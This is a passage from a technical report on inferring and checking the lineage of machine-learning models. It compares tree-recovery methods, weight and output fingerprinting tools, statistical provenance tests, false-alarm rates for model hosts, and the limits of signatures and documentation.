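With P as the root, the lowest-scoring arrow into B comes from P, at 16, and the lowest into C comes from A, at 4. The lowest into A comes from C, at 7.45, compared with 8 from P. But A and C can't be each other's parent. Making P the parent of A instead adds 0.55 to the total, while making P the parent of C adds 8. The algorithm therefore makes P the parent of A, which gives the true tree, with a total score of 28.

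MoTHer isn't given the root, so it identifies P correctly only if every tree with a different root has a higher total. The lowest total is 31.45 with A or B as the root and 34.90 with C. The best trees for all four roots contain the same three links. In this example, the distances determine which models to connect, and the penalties determine which one is the base.

### Accuracy on purpose-made families

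Horwitz and colleagues trained over 500 image models to test the method. Each of the four main test sets has 105 models, divided into five families. Each family starts from a different published Vision Transformer with about 86 million weights, which has four children and 16 grandchildren. A link counts as correct only if it connects the right two models in the right direction.

| Fine-tuning method | Correct links |
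|---|---|
| LoRA, ranks from 8 to 64 | 100% |
| LoRA, all rank 16 | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 94% |
| Some LoRA, some full | 90% |

The last figure is uncertain. The paper's text gives 90%, which matches the score for each of the five families, but the results table lists 83% for the whole set. Kurtosis caused all the errors in the fully fine-tuned set. Using the rank of the difference helped considerably with LoRA models. When the researchers replaced it with Euclidean distance, accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 78%.

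Deeper family trees were somewhat harder to recover. MoTHer recovered 79% of the links in a five-level family of 121 models, compared with 85% in the three-level family from the same base.

Pruning and quantisation had little effect on MoTHer's accuracy. For these tests the researchers trained a new set of fully fine-tuned models, on which MoTHer scored 89%. Accuracy was 85% after they set the smallest 90% of weights to zero, and 68% after they removed 99%. Random guessing would score about 5%. Quantising half of the models to 16-bit or 8-bit weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

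Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 were the only models in these experiments that other people had made. MoTHer found three of the four links between them, but it placed version 1.4 under version 1.3, although the model cards describe the two as siblings.

These results come from favourable conditions. Apart from Stable Diffusion, the models were small, the researchers had trained all the fine-tunes themselves, and no model was missing from any family. They also told the clustering software how many families to find, which a host would not know. If this number is too low, MoTHer joins unrelated families with a false link. If it is too high, MoTHer splits a family, and one of its fine-tunes appears to be a base model.

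### How one wrong link affects the rest

Counting correct links understates the damage an error can do. Suppose that in the worked example kurtosis comes out slightly higher for A than for P. The best-scoring tree then has A as the root, P as its child, and B as P's child. Two of the three arrows are still right, but B now appears to descend from A. A host that relied on this tree would look for A's licence terms and security flaws in B, even though B was not derived from A.

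An error in the middle of a tree affects the ancestry of every model below it. If MoTHer attached a model to its grandparent by mistake, all of that model's descendants would lose the same ancestor, but this would count as only one error in the score. Long lines of descent are therefore less reliable than single links. If 79% of links are correct and errors are independent, all four links from the root to a model on the fifth level will be correct only about 39% of the time.

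A missing model has similar effects. Without P, the minimum-weight tree for the other three makes B a child of A, with a weight of 24, because the algorithm has to connect B to something. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* found that 1,612 of the 33,870 source models identified on Hugging Face had been deleted. One of them was the original repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which 3,038 other models still named as their source.

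### Charting undocumented models on Hugging Face

In the same paper, Horwitz and four co-authors propose a Model Atlas, a single graph of all public models. Each arrow would record how one model became another, for example by fine-tuning or quantisation, and each model's entry would include details such as its licence and accuracy. Since most of this information is undocumented, they propose to infer it from the weights and from regular patterns in how people publish models.

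Their method for finding the missing links processes models in order of upload, so a parent always comes before its child. It then applies several rules:

- Exact duplicates and quantised copies cannot be parents. A duplicate is exactly as far from every other model as the original is, so distance can't show which of the two is the parent. The rule is safe for quantised copies because 99.41% of those on Hugging Face have no children.
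- Successive checkpoints from one training run form a chain, with each the parent of the next. If a model's distances to its five nearest neighbours rise with the gaps between their upload dates, the method assumes a chain and picks the nearest earlier model.
- Otherwise, it assumes that the neighbours are siblings from one set of experiments, which can be closer to one another than to their parent. It picks the oldest of the neighbours.
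- For a model merge, it takes the parents from the model card, because the popular merging tools usually list them there.

The researchers compared these rules with MoTHer on three families of real models. They also tested a simple baseline that attached every model to the parent with the most children.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common parent | 15.0% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
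| MoTHer | 32.8% | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| Atlas rules | 78.9% | 80.4% | 85.1% |

MoTHer did far worse here than on the purpose-made families, and on the Llama family it scored below even the simple baseline. Quantised copies seem to account for much of the difficulty in that family, since the Atlas method's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 36.6% without its rule about them. Removing this rule made almost no difference for Stable Diffusion 2, but removing the distinction between chains and sets of siblings lowered accuracy there from 85.1% to 71.7%.

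The parents treated as correct in this test came from Hugging Face's metadata, with gaps in the largest families filled in by hand, so some may be wrong. The researchers also kept at most three childless models per parent to limit downloads. Real families have much larger groups of siblings, and the test does not show how well the rules handle them. Laufer and colleagues note that Hugging Face began recording upload dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that date, so upload dates can't show which of two older models came first.

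A partly complete graph can also help fill in missing details. The Atlas paper predicted a model's licence from the most common one among its childless siblings and was right 85% of the time, compared with 49% when it always guessed the most common licence overall. Laufer and colleagues likewise found that two siblings have more similar metadata than a parent and child do. This method predicts the licence that a developer probably declared, which may not be the one that the parent's terms require.

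### Families with more than one design

MoTHer assumes that all the models in a family have the same design, so it can't connect a pruned model to the larger one it came from. Ritch used Spanner, whose distance measure can compare models with different designs, to build trees for 117 language models with documented histories. The aim was to recover 49 groups, each consisting of a model and all its known descendants. Neighbour joining, a standard tree-building method from biology, separated 35 of the groups correctly. NeighborNet, which can also represent conflicting relationships, separated 40. With distances based on the models' outputs, neighbour joining recovered 20 groups and NeighborNet recovered 19.

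Neighbour joining places every model at the tip of a branch, with no arrows from parent to child. Its tree shows which models belong together, but the host still has to work out which member of a group is the parent. Spanner's main attraction is its low cost. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models with one another, each with 8 billion weights, would take about 17 hours and $30 of computing, not counting downloads.

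### Models with several parents

A tree-building algorithm gives a merged model only one parent, and nothing in the resulting tree shows that another is missing.

A merged model may be no closer to its parents than to their base. Suppose the base is at (0, 0) and its two children are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). An equal merge of the children is at (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from both children and from the base. A tree-building method could choose any of the three as the parent, and if it chose the base, the merge would look like an ordinary fine-tune. In Ritch's tests on real models, the median distance from a merge to its parents was 0.146, almost the same as the 0.141 between a fine-tune and its base. Unrelated models were about 1.57 apart.

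Horwitz and colleagues tried to identify both parents in a small experiment with MoTHer's image models. They averaged the weights of three unrelated base models in pairs and fine-tuned the results. Each descendant had a cosine similarity between 0.19 and 0.98 with both of its merged ancestors, and about zero with the third base model. The method identified every pair of parents correctly. But people usually merge fine-tunes of one base, and those all have similarities close to 1.

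### Recovering the recipe of a merge

modelDNA, the tool that Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026, can work out the proportions in such a merge. It also avoids downloading whole models. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes.

The tool reads 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive entries from each large weight matrix. It calculates their positions from the matrix's role, layer and size, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same design. This makes it possible to decompose a merge from the samples alone. If a merge is 60% of one model and 40% of another, every sampled entry is at least approximately the same mix of the two models' entries at that position.

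An ordinary least-squares fit for the proportions would be unstable, because the parents' weights are nearly identical. modelDNA therefore requires the proportions to add up to 1, which lets it subtract the shared base x₀ from every model:

y − x₀ ≈ Σᵢ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

Here y is the sample from the merge, xᵢ is the sample from the i-th candidate parent, and βᵢ is that parent's share. Any share left over belongs to the base. The subtraction leaves the change that each fine-tune made, and these changes usually point in very different directions.

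For example, let the base be (10, 10), the candidates (11, 10) and (10, 12), and the merge (10.6, 10.8). Subtracting the base leaves (1, 0) and (0, 2) for the candidates and (0.6, 0.8) for the merge. The candidates' shares are therefore 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1, so the base's share is 0.

Adding a candidate parent always improves the fit slightly, even if it had no part in making the model. modelDNA therefore measures the fraction of the best single parent's error that disappears when a mixture of parents is allowed. An exact merge scores close to 1, a merge that someone later fine-tuned scores about 0.4, and an ordinary fine-tune tested with an irrelevant second parent scores about 0.25. modelDNA reports a merge only when the score is at least 0.30.

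Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on models with published histories. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp blends two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that vary by layer. The tool recovered the attention layers' proportions with a correlation of 0.999, and the overall score was 0.78. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labeled the result ambiguous because the score was only 0.219. Two of the parents differed from the base in almost the same way, and the merging method had added random noise.

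The answer also depends on which candidates the user supplies. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B. When the list included Monarch-7B and two decoys, the tool gave Monarch-7B a share of 1.000. When the list included more distant ancestors but not the parent, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. It correctly did not classify the model as a merge, but someone who read only the shares might have mistaken them for the proportions of a merge.

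### modelDNA's verdicts and graph

Users who have no candidates in mind can scan a model against a database of 37 base models. The scan combines four measurements: the spread of the weights in each layer, the similarity of the normalization weights and biases, the cosine similarity of the sampled entries, and the largest singular values. A logistic model, which converts a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, turns them into a probability. If a measurement is unavailable, the tool substitutes the average for unrelated models. The result is one of eight verdicts:

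| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | Same weights as a known model |
| Quantised copy | Same weights at lower precision |
| Fine-tune | Light changes to a known model |
| Same lineage | Heavier further training |
| Likely merge | Strong matches in two different families |
| Same family, unresolved | Probability of 0.50 to 0.90, or a near tie within a family |
| No match | No sufficiently similar model in the database |
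| Insufficient | Too little usable evidence |

Most merges will not get the merge verdict, because their parents usually come from the same family. This is why AlphaMonarch-7B was labeled "same family, unresolved".

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the scan on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent, and it ranked the right parent first every time. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943, and the highest among 107 unrelated pairs was 0.660, so no unrelated pair reached the reporting threshold of 0.90. They say that no result falls between 0.50 and 0.90, but the 0.660 result does.

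The probabilities are less trustworthy than the ranking. The researchers fitted the logistic model to artificial data, and they warn that 13 real cases are too few to check its calibration. A reported 0.94 therefore does not mean that 94% of such matches are genuine. Two of the four measurements also resemble those that accusers relied on in the Pangu and Solar disputes. For these reasons, an auditor should look at the separate scores, especially if the sampled weights do not match.

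The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B because it can't line up models of different depths, and SOLAR's developers had enlarged a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It also mislabelled a very light fine-tune of Llama 2 as a quantised copy, although it identified the correct parent.

The project publishes a graph of 55 models with 116 links, based on 475 comparisons between models of compatible depth. A set of trees with 55 models can have at most 54 links, so unless many of the models are merges, many of the 116 links must connect models that are related but are not parent and child. A host can use the graph to find relatives, but can't treat every link as direct descent.

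### Trees from likelihoods

Ogawa and colleagues' likelihood-based method, introduced in November 2026, can work through online services that report the likelihood of a given answer. Fine-tuning raises the likelihood a model assigns to its training examples, and a child model usually keeps some of its parent's increase.

For every ordered pair of models, the method, called TRACE-Edge, calculates how much the average log-likelihood changes on each task from the first model to the second. If the first is the parent, there should be a gain on one task and little change on the others. The score for the pair is

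δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δₘᵢₙ|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes and δₘᵢₙ is the lowest. The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on maths, which raises its maths performance by 0.6, and then fine-tunes the result on translation, which raises its translation performance by 0.5. From the maths model to the final model, only translation changes, so the score is 0.5. From the base to the final model, both tasks improve, so the score is 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.1. From the final model back to the maths model, translation falls by 0.5, so the score is −0.5. The first score is the highest, so the method selects the maths model as the final model's parent.

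Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine language models to test it. The table shows how often each method found the correct parent when the researchers told it which model was the root:

| Method | With the training examples | With similar, unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| TRACE-Set, a simpler version | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| Output similarity | 62.0% | 50.7% |
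| Every model attached to the root | 31.7% | 31.7% |

TRACE-Set, which looks for models whose learned tasks differ by exactly one, was the more accurate version when the training examples were available. Outsiders rarely have those examples, and without them neither version was much better than comparing outputs. Earlier fine-tuning was the first to become hard to detect. Likelihoods on unseen examples correctly showed a gain on an ancestor's task in only 46% of cases, compared with 92% on the training examples.

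The method also needs a list of all the tasks in the tree, assumes that no intermediate model is missing, and excludes merges. If the root is unknown, the researchers choose the model whose likelihoods vary least between tasks. With the training examples, this identified the correct root in 22 of the 25 trees. All three errors were in the nine-model trees, where TRACE-Edge's average accuracy fell from 80% to 65%. A simple tree built from weight differences found every link in the test trees, but not their directions, so likelihoods are mainly useful when the weights are unavailable.

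## Checking declared parentage on a model repository

When someone uploads a model, they may name its parent or leave the field blank, and the host usually has to decide how far to trust that entry. It rarely needs a whole family tree. Checks that take little compute can settle many cases, but only if the host knows how often each check gives a wrong answer.

### Who needs to know a model's parent

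Buyers have lately become the most visible group. On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen warn that removing such models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) finds that much of this use is hard to track, and one set of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

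Buyers can find it difficult to check a model's parentage, as happened with Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) describes an inquiry that began in April 2026. It included a letter to Anysphere about Composer 2, a Cursor model reportedly built on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a separate letter, Senator Cotton's office called this especially concerning because large defence contractors write software with Cursor. Those contractors bought the tool from an American company and could not tell from its name whose weights it used.

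Licensors look for unacknowledged descendants of their models, and safety teams look for descendants that may have inherited a flaw. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which planted backdoors survived later fine-tuning, but notes that not every trait persists. A safety team can therefore use a list of descendants to decide which models to test, but it needs the tests to find out which ones have the flaw.

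### A procedure in six steps

| Step | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the declared parent | Almost nothing | Blank, mistaken and false entries |
| 2. Compare configuration and tokenizer | Milliseconds | Copies with an altered design |
| 3. Run a cheap weight screen | A download and ordinary processor time | Parents outside the reference database, heavily altered models |
| 4. Send hits to a stronger test | Graphics-card time, sometimes the developer's help | Distillation, determined disguise |
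| 5. Record the result and its uncertainty | A few minutes of staff time | Any change to the files afterwards |
| 6. Let the uploader answer | Staff time and delay | Uploaders who lie or never reply |

### What the declaration is worth

A model card often names the base model even if the metadata field is blank. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) measures how often this happens in HuggingBench, a benchmark that other researchers built from a December 2024 crawl of Hugging Face. One of the benchmark's tasks is to name the base of a derived model. Its published cards lack the metadata block that may contain the base_model field, so Podstawski extracted every model name from the remaining text and ranked the names in order of appearance.

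The list included the correct base for 54.3% of 2,055 test cases and ranked it first for 54.2%. When the base appears in a model card at all, it is almost always the first model named, so a short script can do this step. A standard method that predicts missing links from the graph of known ones ranked the correct base first in only 44.2% of cases, but it scored slightly higher than the script (0.549 against 0.542) on a measure that also gives partial credit for lower ranks.

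Two features of the test limit what a host can conclude from it. Every test case had a base on record, whereas most models on Hugging Face have no usable record. The benchmark also takes its correct answers from the site, so a match shows only that two statements agree, and both may come from the same uploader. Cisco, the networking and security company, notes that repositories often don't verify claims about parentage, and that a developer can describe a modified copy as trained from scratch.

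### Configuration and tokenizer

Before downloading any weights, a host can compare two tiny files from a model with those of its declared parent. The configuration file gives the model's design, such as the number of layers and their width. The tokenizer file defines how text is split into tokens.

A mismatch between a model's configuration and its declared parent's is useful because the uploader should be able to explain it. If a declared fine-tune has 28 layers and its parent has 32, the developer may have pruned the parent or named the wrong one. A match is much weaker evidence. Cisco's announcement of its Model Provenance Kit, a free tool for checking whether two models share an origin, is inconsistent on this point. It describes a first stage that confidently classifies two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical, but it also correctly states that a configuration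 file cannot show whether anyone copied the weights. A host should treat identical configurations as a reason to examine the weights, not as proof that the models are related.

A shared tokenizer doesn't establish parentage either. StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer, although neither descends from the other. Cisco's kit reports tokenizer similarity but leaves it out of the score because counting it would produce false alarms.

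### A cheap screen of the weights

If the configuration does not settle the matter, the kit takes five measurements from the weights:

- how similar the embeddings of different tokens are to one another
- how large those embeddings are
- the normalization weights
- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- the cosine similarity of a sample of matching layers

It combines them into a score between 0 and 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a shared origin. A user can compare two named models, or scan one model against a database of about 150 base models, roughly four times as many as modelDNA covers. The kit needs no graphics card and stores each model's measurements for reuse.

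Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models and reports four errors. All four seem to be related pairs that the kit missed, such as a 12-layer model distilled to four layers of half the width, and a model whose developers rebuilt the vocabulary for a specialist field. If so, the kit found 51 of the 55 related pairs and raised no false alarms. No false alarms in 56 pairs is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

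Some of the missed relatives reflect Cisco's definition of a relative, which includes distilled models even if they inherited no weights.

The combined score also doesn't show how many measurements it is based on. If two models have different numbers of layers, the kit leaves out any measurement it can't make and gives the others more influence. A score of 0.75 from all five measurements is better evidence than 0.75 from three, particularly if one of the three is the similarity of normalization weights, which misled the accusers in the Solar dispute. A host should store the separate measurements along with the total.

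### The Nemotron and Qwen study

In August 2026, the companies Cisco and VAIL tested whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company retrains and renames it. They chose NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA documents their origins. Some descend from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama, and some from NVIDIA's own base models.

Chang and colleagues took each Nemotron model in a catalogue of 184 models, found its 15 nearest neighbours by the kit's weight score, and counted how many were Qwen models. VAIL did the same with the 100 nearest neighbours in its own catalogue of 1,159 models, using a fingerprint calculated from each model's outputs on fixed inputs.

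| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco (weights) | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL (outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. When the researchers shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times, no shuffle matched that order as well as the real grouping did in Cisco's data, and only one did in VAIL's. They warn that many of the models are variants from one development series, so the evidence is weaker than these counts suggest.

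The result holds for groups but is little help with a single model. In Cisco's data, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both among the Qwen-based models and among those built on NVIDIA's own bases. A host that saw three Qwen models among an upload's 15 neighbours could not tell which group the upload belonged to. The methods also differ on the middle row, where NVIDIA's own models are closer to Qwen than average in their outputs but not in their weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain this, although Chang and colleagues say that differences between the two catalogues could also explain it.

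For buyers, the documented cases matter more than the statistics. NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so a rule that sorts models by the publisher's country would class it as American even though it descends from Chinese weights. Chang and colleagues add that such a rule can be too strict, because a foreign publisher may have no access to a model that a company runs on its own machines. A buyer should look at who hosts and updates the model if the worry is remote access, and at the weights if the worry is inherited flaws.

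### Testing models whose weights are closed

To judge a model that is available only as an online service, an auditor needs a baseline for how similar unrelated models' answers are. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, obtain that baseline from control models that are not suspected parents:

1. Send the same prompts to the suspect model, the candidate parents and the controls.
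2. Find the model whose outputs agree with the suspect's most often. If it is a control, stop and report no parent.
3. Otherwise, test whether that candidate's lead over each control is too large to be chance, with a correction for the number of controls.

Suppose a candidate gives the same next token as the suspect on 700 of 1,000 prompts, and the closest of 100 controls does so on 620. If the two models really agreed with the suspect equally often, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.008% of the time. Multiplying by 100 to account for the number of controls gives 0.8%, which is still below a 1% threshold.

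The choice of controls matters because if the candidate and the suspect learned from similar data and none of the controls did, the candidate will match the suspect better than the controls do, even if the two are unrelated. A model distilled from the candidate could also pass the test, as could a sibling. When there are several plausible parents, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a method that returns a set of candidates that should include the true parents at a chosen confidence level. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the amount of data grows.

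Li and colleagues applied Nikolic and colleagues' test to the 176 language models from their work on direction. They compared 160 fine-tunes with their own bases and ran 2,400 comparisons between fine-tunes and the bases of other families.

| | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 146 | 1 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 2,399 |

The test flagged 147 pairs, of which 146 were related (99.3% precision). It found 146 of the 160 related pairs (91.3% recall) and left 99.96% of the unrelated pairs unflagged (specificity).

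### How many false alarms to expect

These figures look good enough for automatic enforcement, but they come from a test in which one pair in 16 was related. A host that compares 1,000 models with one another runs about 500,000 comparisons, nearly all of them between unrelated models. At a specificity of 99.96%, that gives about 200 false alarms. Whether they swamp the real hits depends on how many related pairs there are:

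| Related pairs among 500,000 | Real hits | False alarms | Share of hits that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31,250 (one in 16, as in the test) | 28,516 | 195 | 99.3% |
| 500 | 456 | 208 | 69% |
| 50 | 46 | 208 | 18% |

The estimate of 200 false alarms is very uncertain because it rests on a single error in 2,400 trials. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to about 1,160 false alarms in 500,000 comparisons, and the real range is wider because the same 16 base models appear throughout the test.

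The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to make fewer comparisons. Checking 1,000 uploads against a database of 150 base models takes 150,000 comparisons and would produce about 60 false alarms. Checking each upload only against its declared parent takes 1,000 comparisons and, even if every declaration were false, would wrongly confirm fewer than one of them on average.

In that last case, missed relatives become the larger problem. If all 1,000 declarations were true, a test with a recall of 91.3% would fail to confirm about 87 of them, and a host that treated each failure as proof of a false declaration would wrongly accuse those uploaders. When a test doesn't confirm a declaration, the host should therefore run another test or ask the uploader about it, and never impose a penalty.

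### Stronger tests for the hits

A second test can remove most of the remaining false alarms if its errors are unrelated to the first test's. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would reduce 208 false alarms to about two. Shared training data could mislead two tests that both rely on outputs, so the second should compare weights where possible. For models of the same design, the test on the order of hidden units is the best choice, because its p-values can fall far below the two in a million needed to expect only one false alarm in 500,000 comparisons. Pruned or enlarged models need one of the alignment methods, which have no proven error rate.

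If the host also needs to know which model came first, Witness Overlap is fast enough to run on every confirmed family. Li and colleagues processed all 176 models in about eight hours on one graphics card. To test what happens if the earlier screening lets in a model that doesn't belong, they added one Llama 3 8B model to a family of 11 Mistral 7B models, or the reverse, in 22 combinations. The method still found the right base every time, and with all available witnesses it ordered all 220 parent–child pairs correctly.

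A dispute over one particular parent may justify a more demanding method. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, propose one for a trusted authority that can obtain both sets of weights. The claimant supplies the alleged parent, the weights from which the parent's own training started, and a set of test inputs related to the parent's training data. The authority then builds a third model:

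θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

Here θ₀ is the parent's starting weights, θ_P the parent's final weights and θ_C the suspected child's weights. The third model is meant to contain what the child lost or changed during fine-tuning. If the declared parentage is true, the responses of the child and the third model should together account for the parent's. Shang and colleagues trained a small neural network on pairs with known relationships to combine the two sets of responses and score how closely they match.

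The score falls with each generation. In one family of image classifiers, typical scores were 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and grandchild, and below 0.20 for unrelated models. The authority can therefore reject a claim that presents a grandparent as the parent to take credit for a model. On language models, the method detected 97% of true relationships in the Llama 3.1 family and 99% in the Qwen2.5 family, with false-alarm rates of 2% and 1%.

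Those rates suit a single dispute but are too high for a search, because 2% of 500,000 comparisons is 10,000 false alarms. The evidence is also hard to obtain. Meta has not released the random weights from which it trained Llama 3.1, so Shang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 itself as the starting point and treated its fine-tunes as the parents. The Llama results therefore apply to claims that a model descends from a fine-tune of Llama, not from Llama itself. Each language-model check also requires three models to answer 300 prompts five times each, for a total of 4,500 answers.

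Distillation weakens the method. Shang and colleagues distilled stolen image classifiers into small networks of a different design. When the small networks had 65% accuracy, compared with 90% for the originals, the method detected only 76% of cases, though Shang and colleagues call this almost perfect. When accuracy fell to 49%, the method detected 36%.

### Recording the result and hearing the uploader

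If the host records only a label such as "derived from Llama", people will eventually forget how it reached that conclusion. The record should identify the exact version of both models, the test and its settings, the score, the scores of unrelated controls, and the number of comparisons the host ran. A useful entry might read: "Common origin with model B, version 3; hidden-unit test, p below 10⁻³⁰⁰; 150 bases compared; direction not tested."

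Cisco's rules sensibly require a parent–child link to be supported by official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of checkpoints, or authoritative third-party analysis. Statistical similarity alone is a reason to investigate further.

The host should send the evidence to the uploader before publishing it, because many discrepancies have an innocent explanation. The uploader may have named the right family but the wrong version, or may not know that the declared parent was itself a fine-tune of another model. An uploader who disputes the match can offer earlier checkpoints or training records, and the host can publish that reply beside the result. If the uploader doesn't reply, the host should note that in the entry without treating it as an admission.

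### What a signature proves

Developers could make much of this investigation unnecessary by recording a model's origin while they train it. The most mature tool for this is a digital signature. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, published a signing format for models in which the developer lists every file with its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and signs the list. Anyone can then check who signed the files and whether they have changed since, because changing even one weight changes the hash.

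Some companies already sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and describes itself as the first major model hub to offer such signatures. IBM publishes commands for checking its signature on Granite models. OpenSSF has also proposed that hubs automatically sign each upload with the uploader's account identity and display a "signed" status. A hub that does this should explain what "signed" means, because users could easily take it as confirmation of the model's declared parent, which Hugging Face does not verify.

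A valid signature doesn't prove where a model's weights came from, because anyone can copy a model and sign the copy. Hashes can't link a fine-tuned model to its parent either, because even light training gives the file an unrelated hash.

Signing during training comes closer to proving parentage. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a scheme in which the training system obtains a certificate valid for just long enough to sign one model, and the signature goes into a public log. Google (2025) recommends that developers verify a model's signature again whenever they train the model further. If the training system also wrote the parent's hash into the child's signed record, each model would have a verifiable link to its parent. OpenSSF's format has a section for such extra fields, although support for it was still to come in 2025. Google's guarantee assumes that the training system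 is trustworthy, so a developer who controls that system could still record a false parent.

### What documentation adds

Records can cover influences on a model that don't involve inheriting weights. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph of everything that went into a model, with 13 kinds of link. Weight comparison can detect only one kind, the adaptation of an existing model's weights. The others include training data, data that another model generated or filtered, and distillation.

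Hong and colleagues built maps for 15 families of models by hand from published reports, and recorded 2,778 links, some of them nine steps away from the final model. The map for OLMo 3, an unusually open model from the Allen Institute for AI, includes an indirect link to Llama that a licensor might want to know about. OLMo 3's developers avoided using Llama models directly because of the licence, but they trained it on prompts from a dataset that draws on a second dataset, whose creators had used Llama 3.1 to rewrite the prompts. Hong and colleagues call this a potential licence violation, which no test of OLMo 3's weights could have revealed.

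The maps are only as complete as the reports they draw on. In 14 of the 15 maps, some links led to a source that the developers had not named, and the gaps were generally larger for models with closed weights. Current law does little to close these gaps. Hong and colleagues note that California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model produced it. They want developers to be required to name the upstream models and datasets. A host could then use weight tests to spot-check the one kind of link those tests can detect, and an uploader caught omitting a parent could expect questions about the rest of the record.
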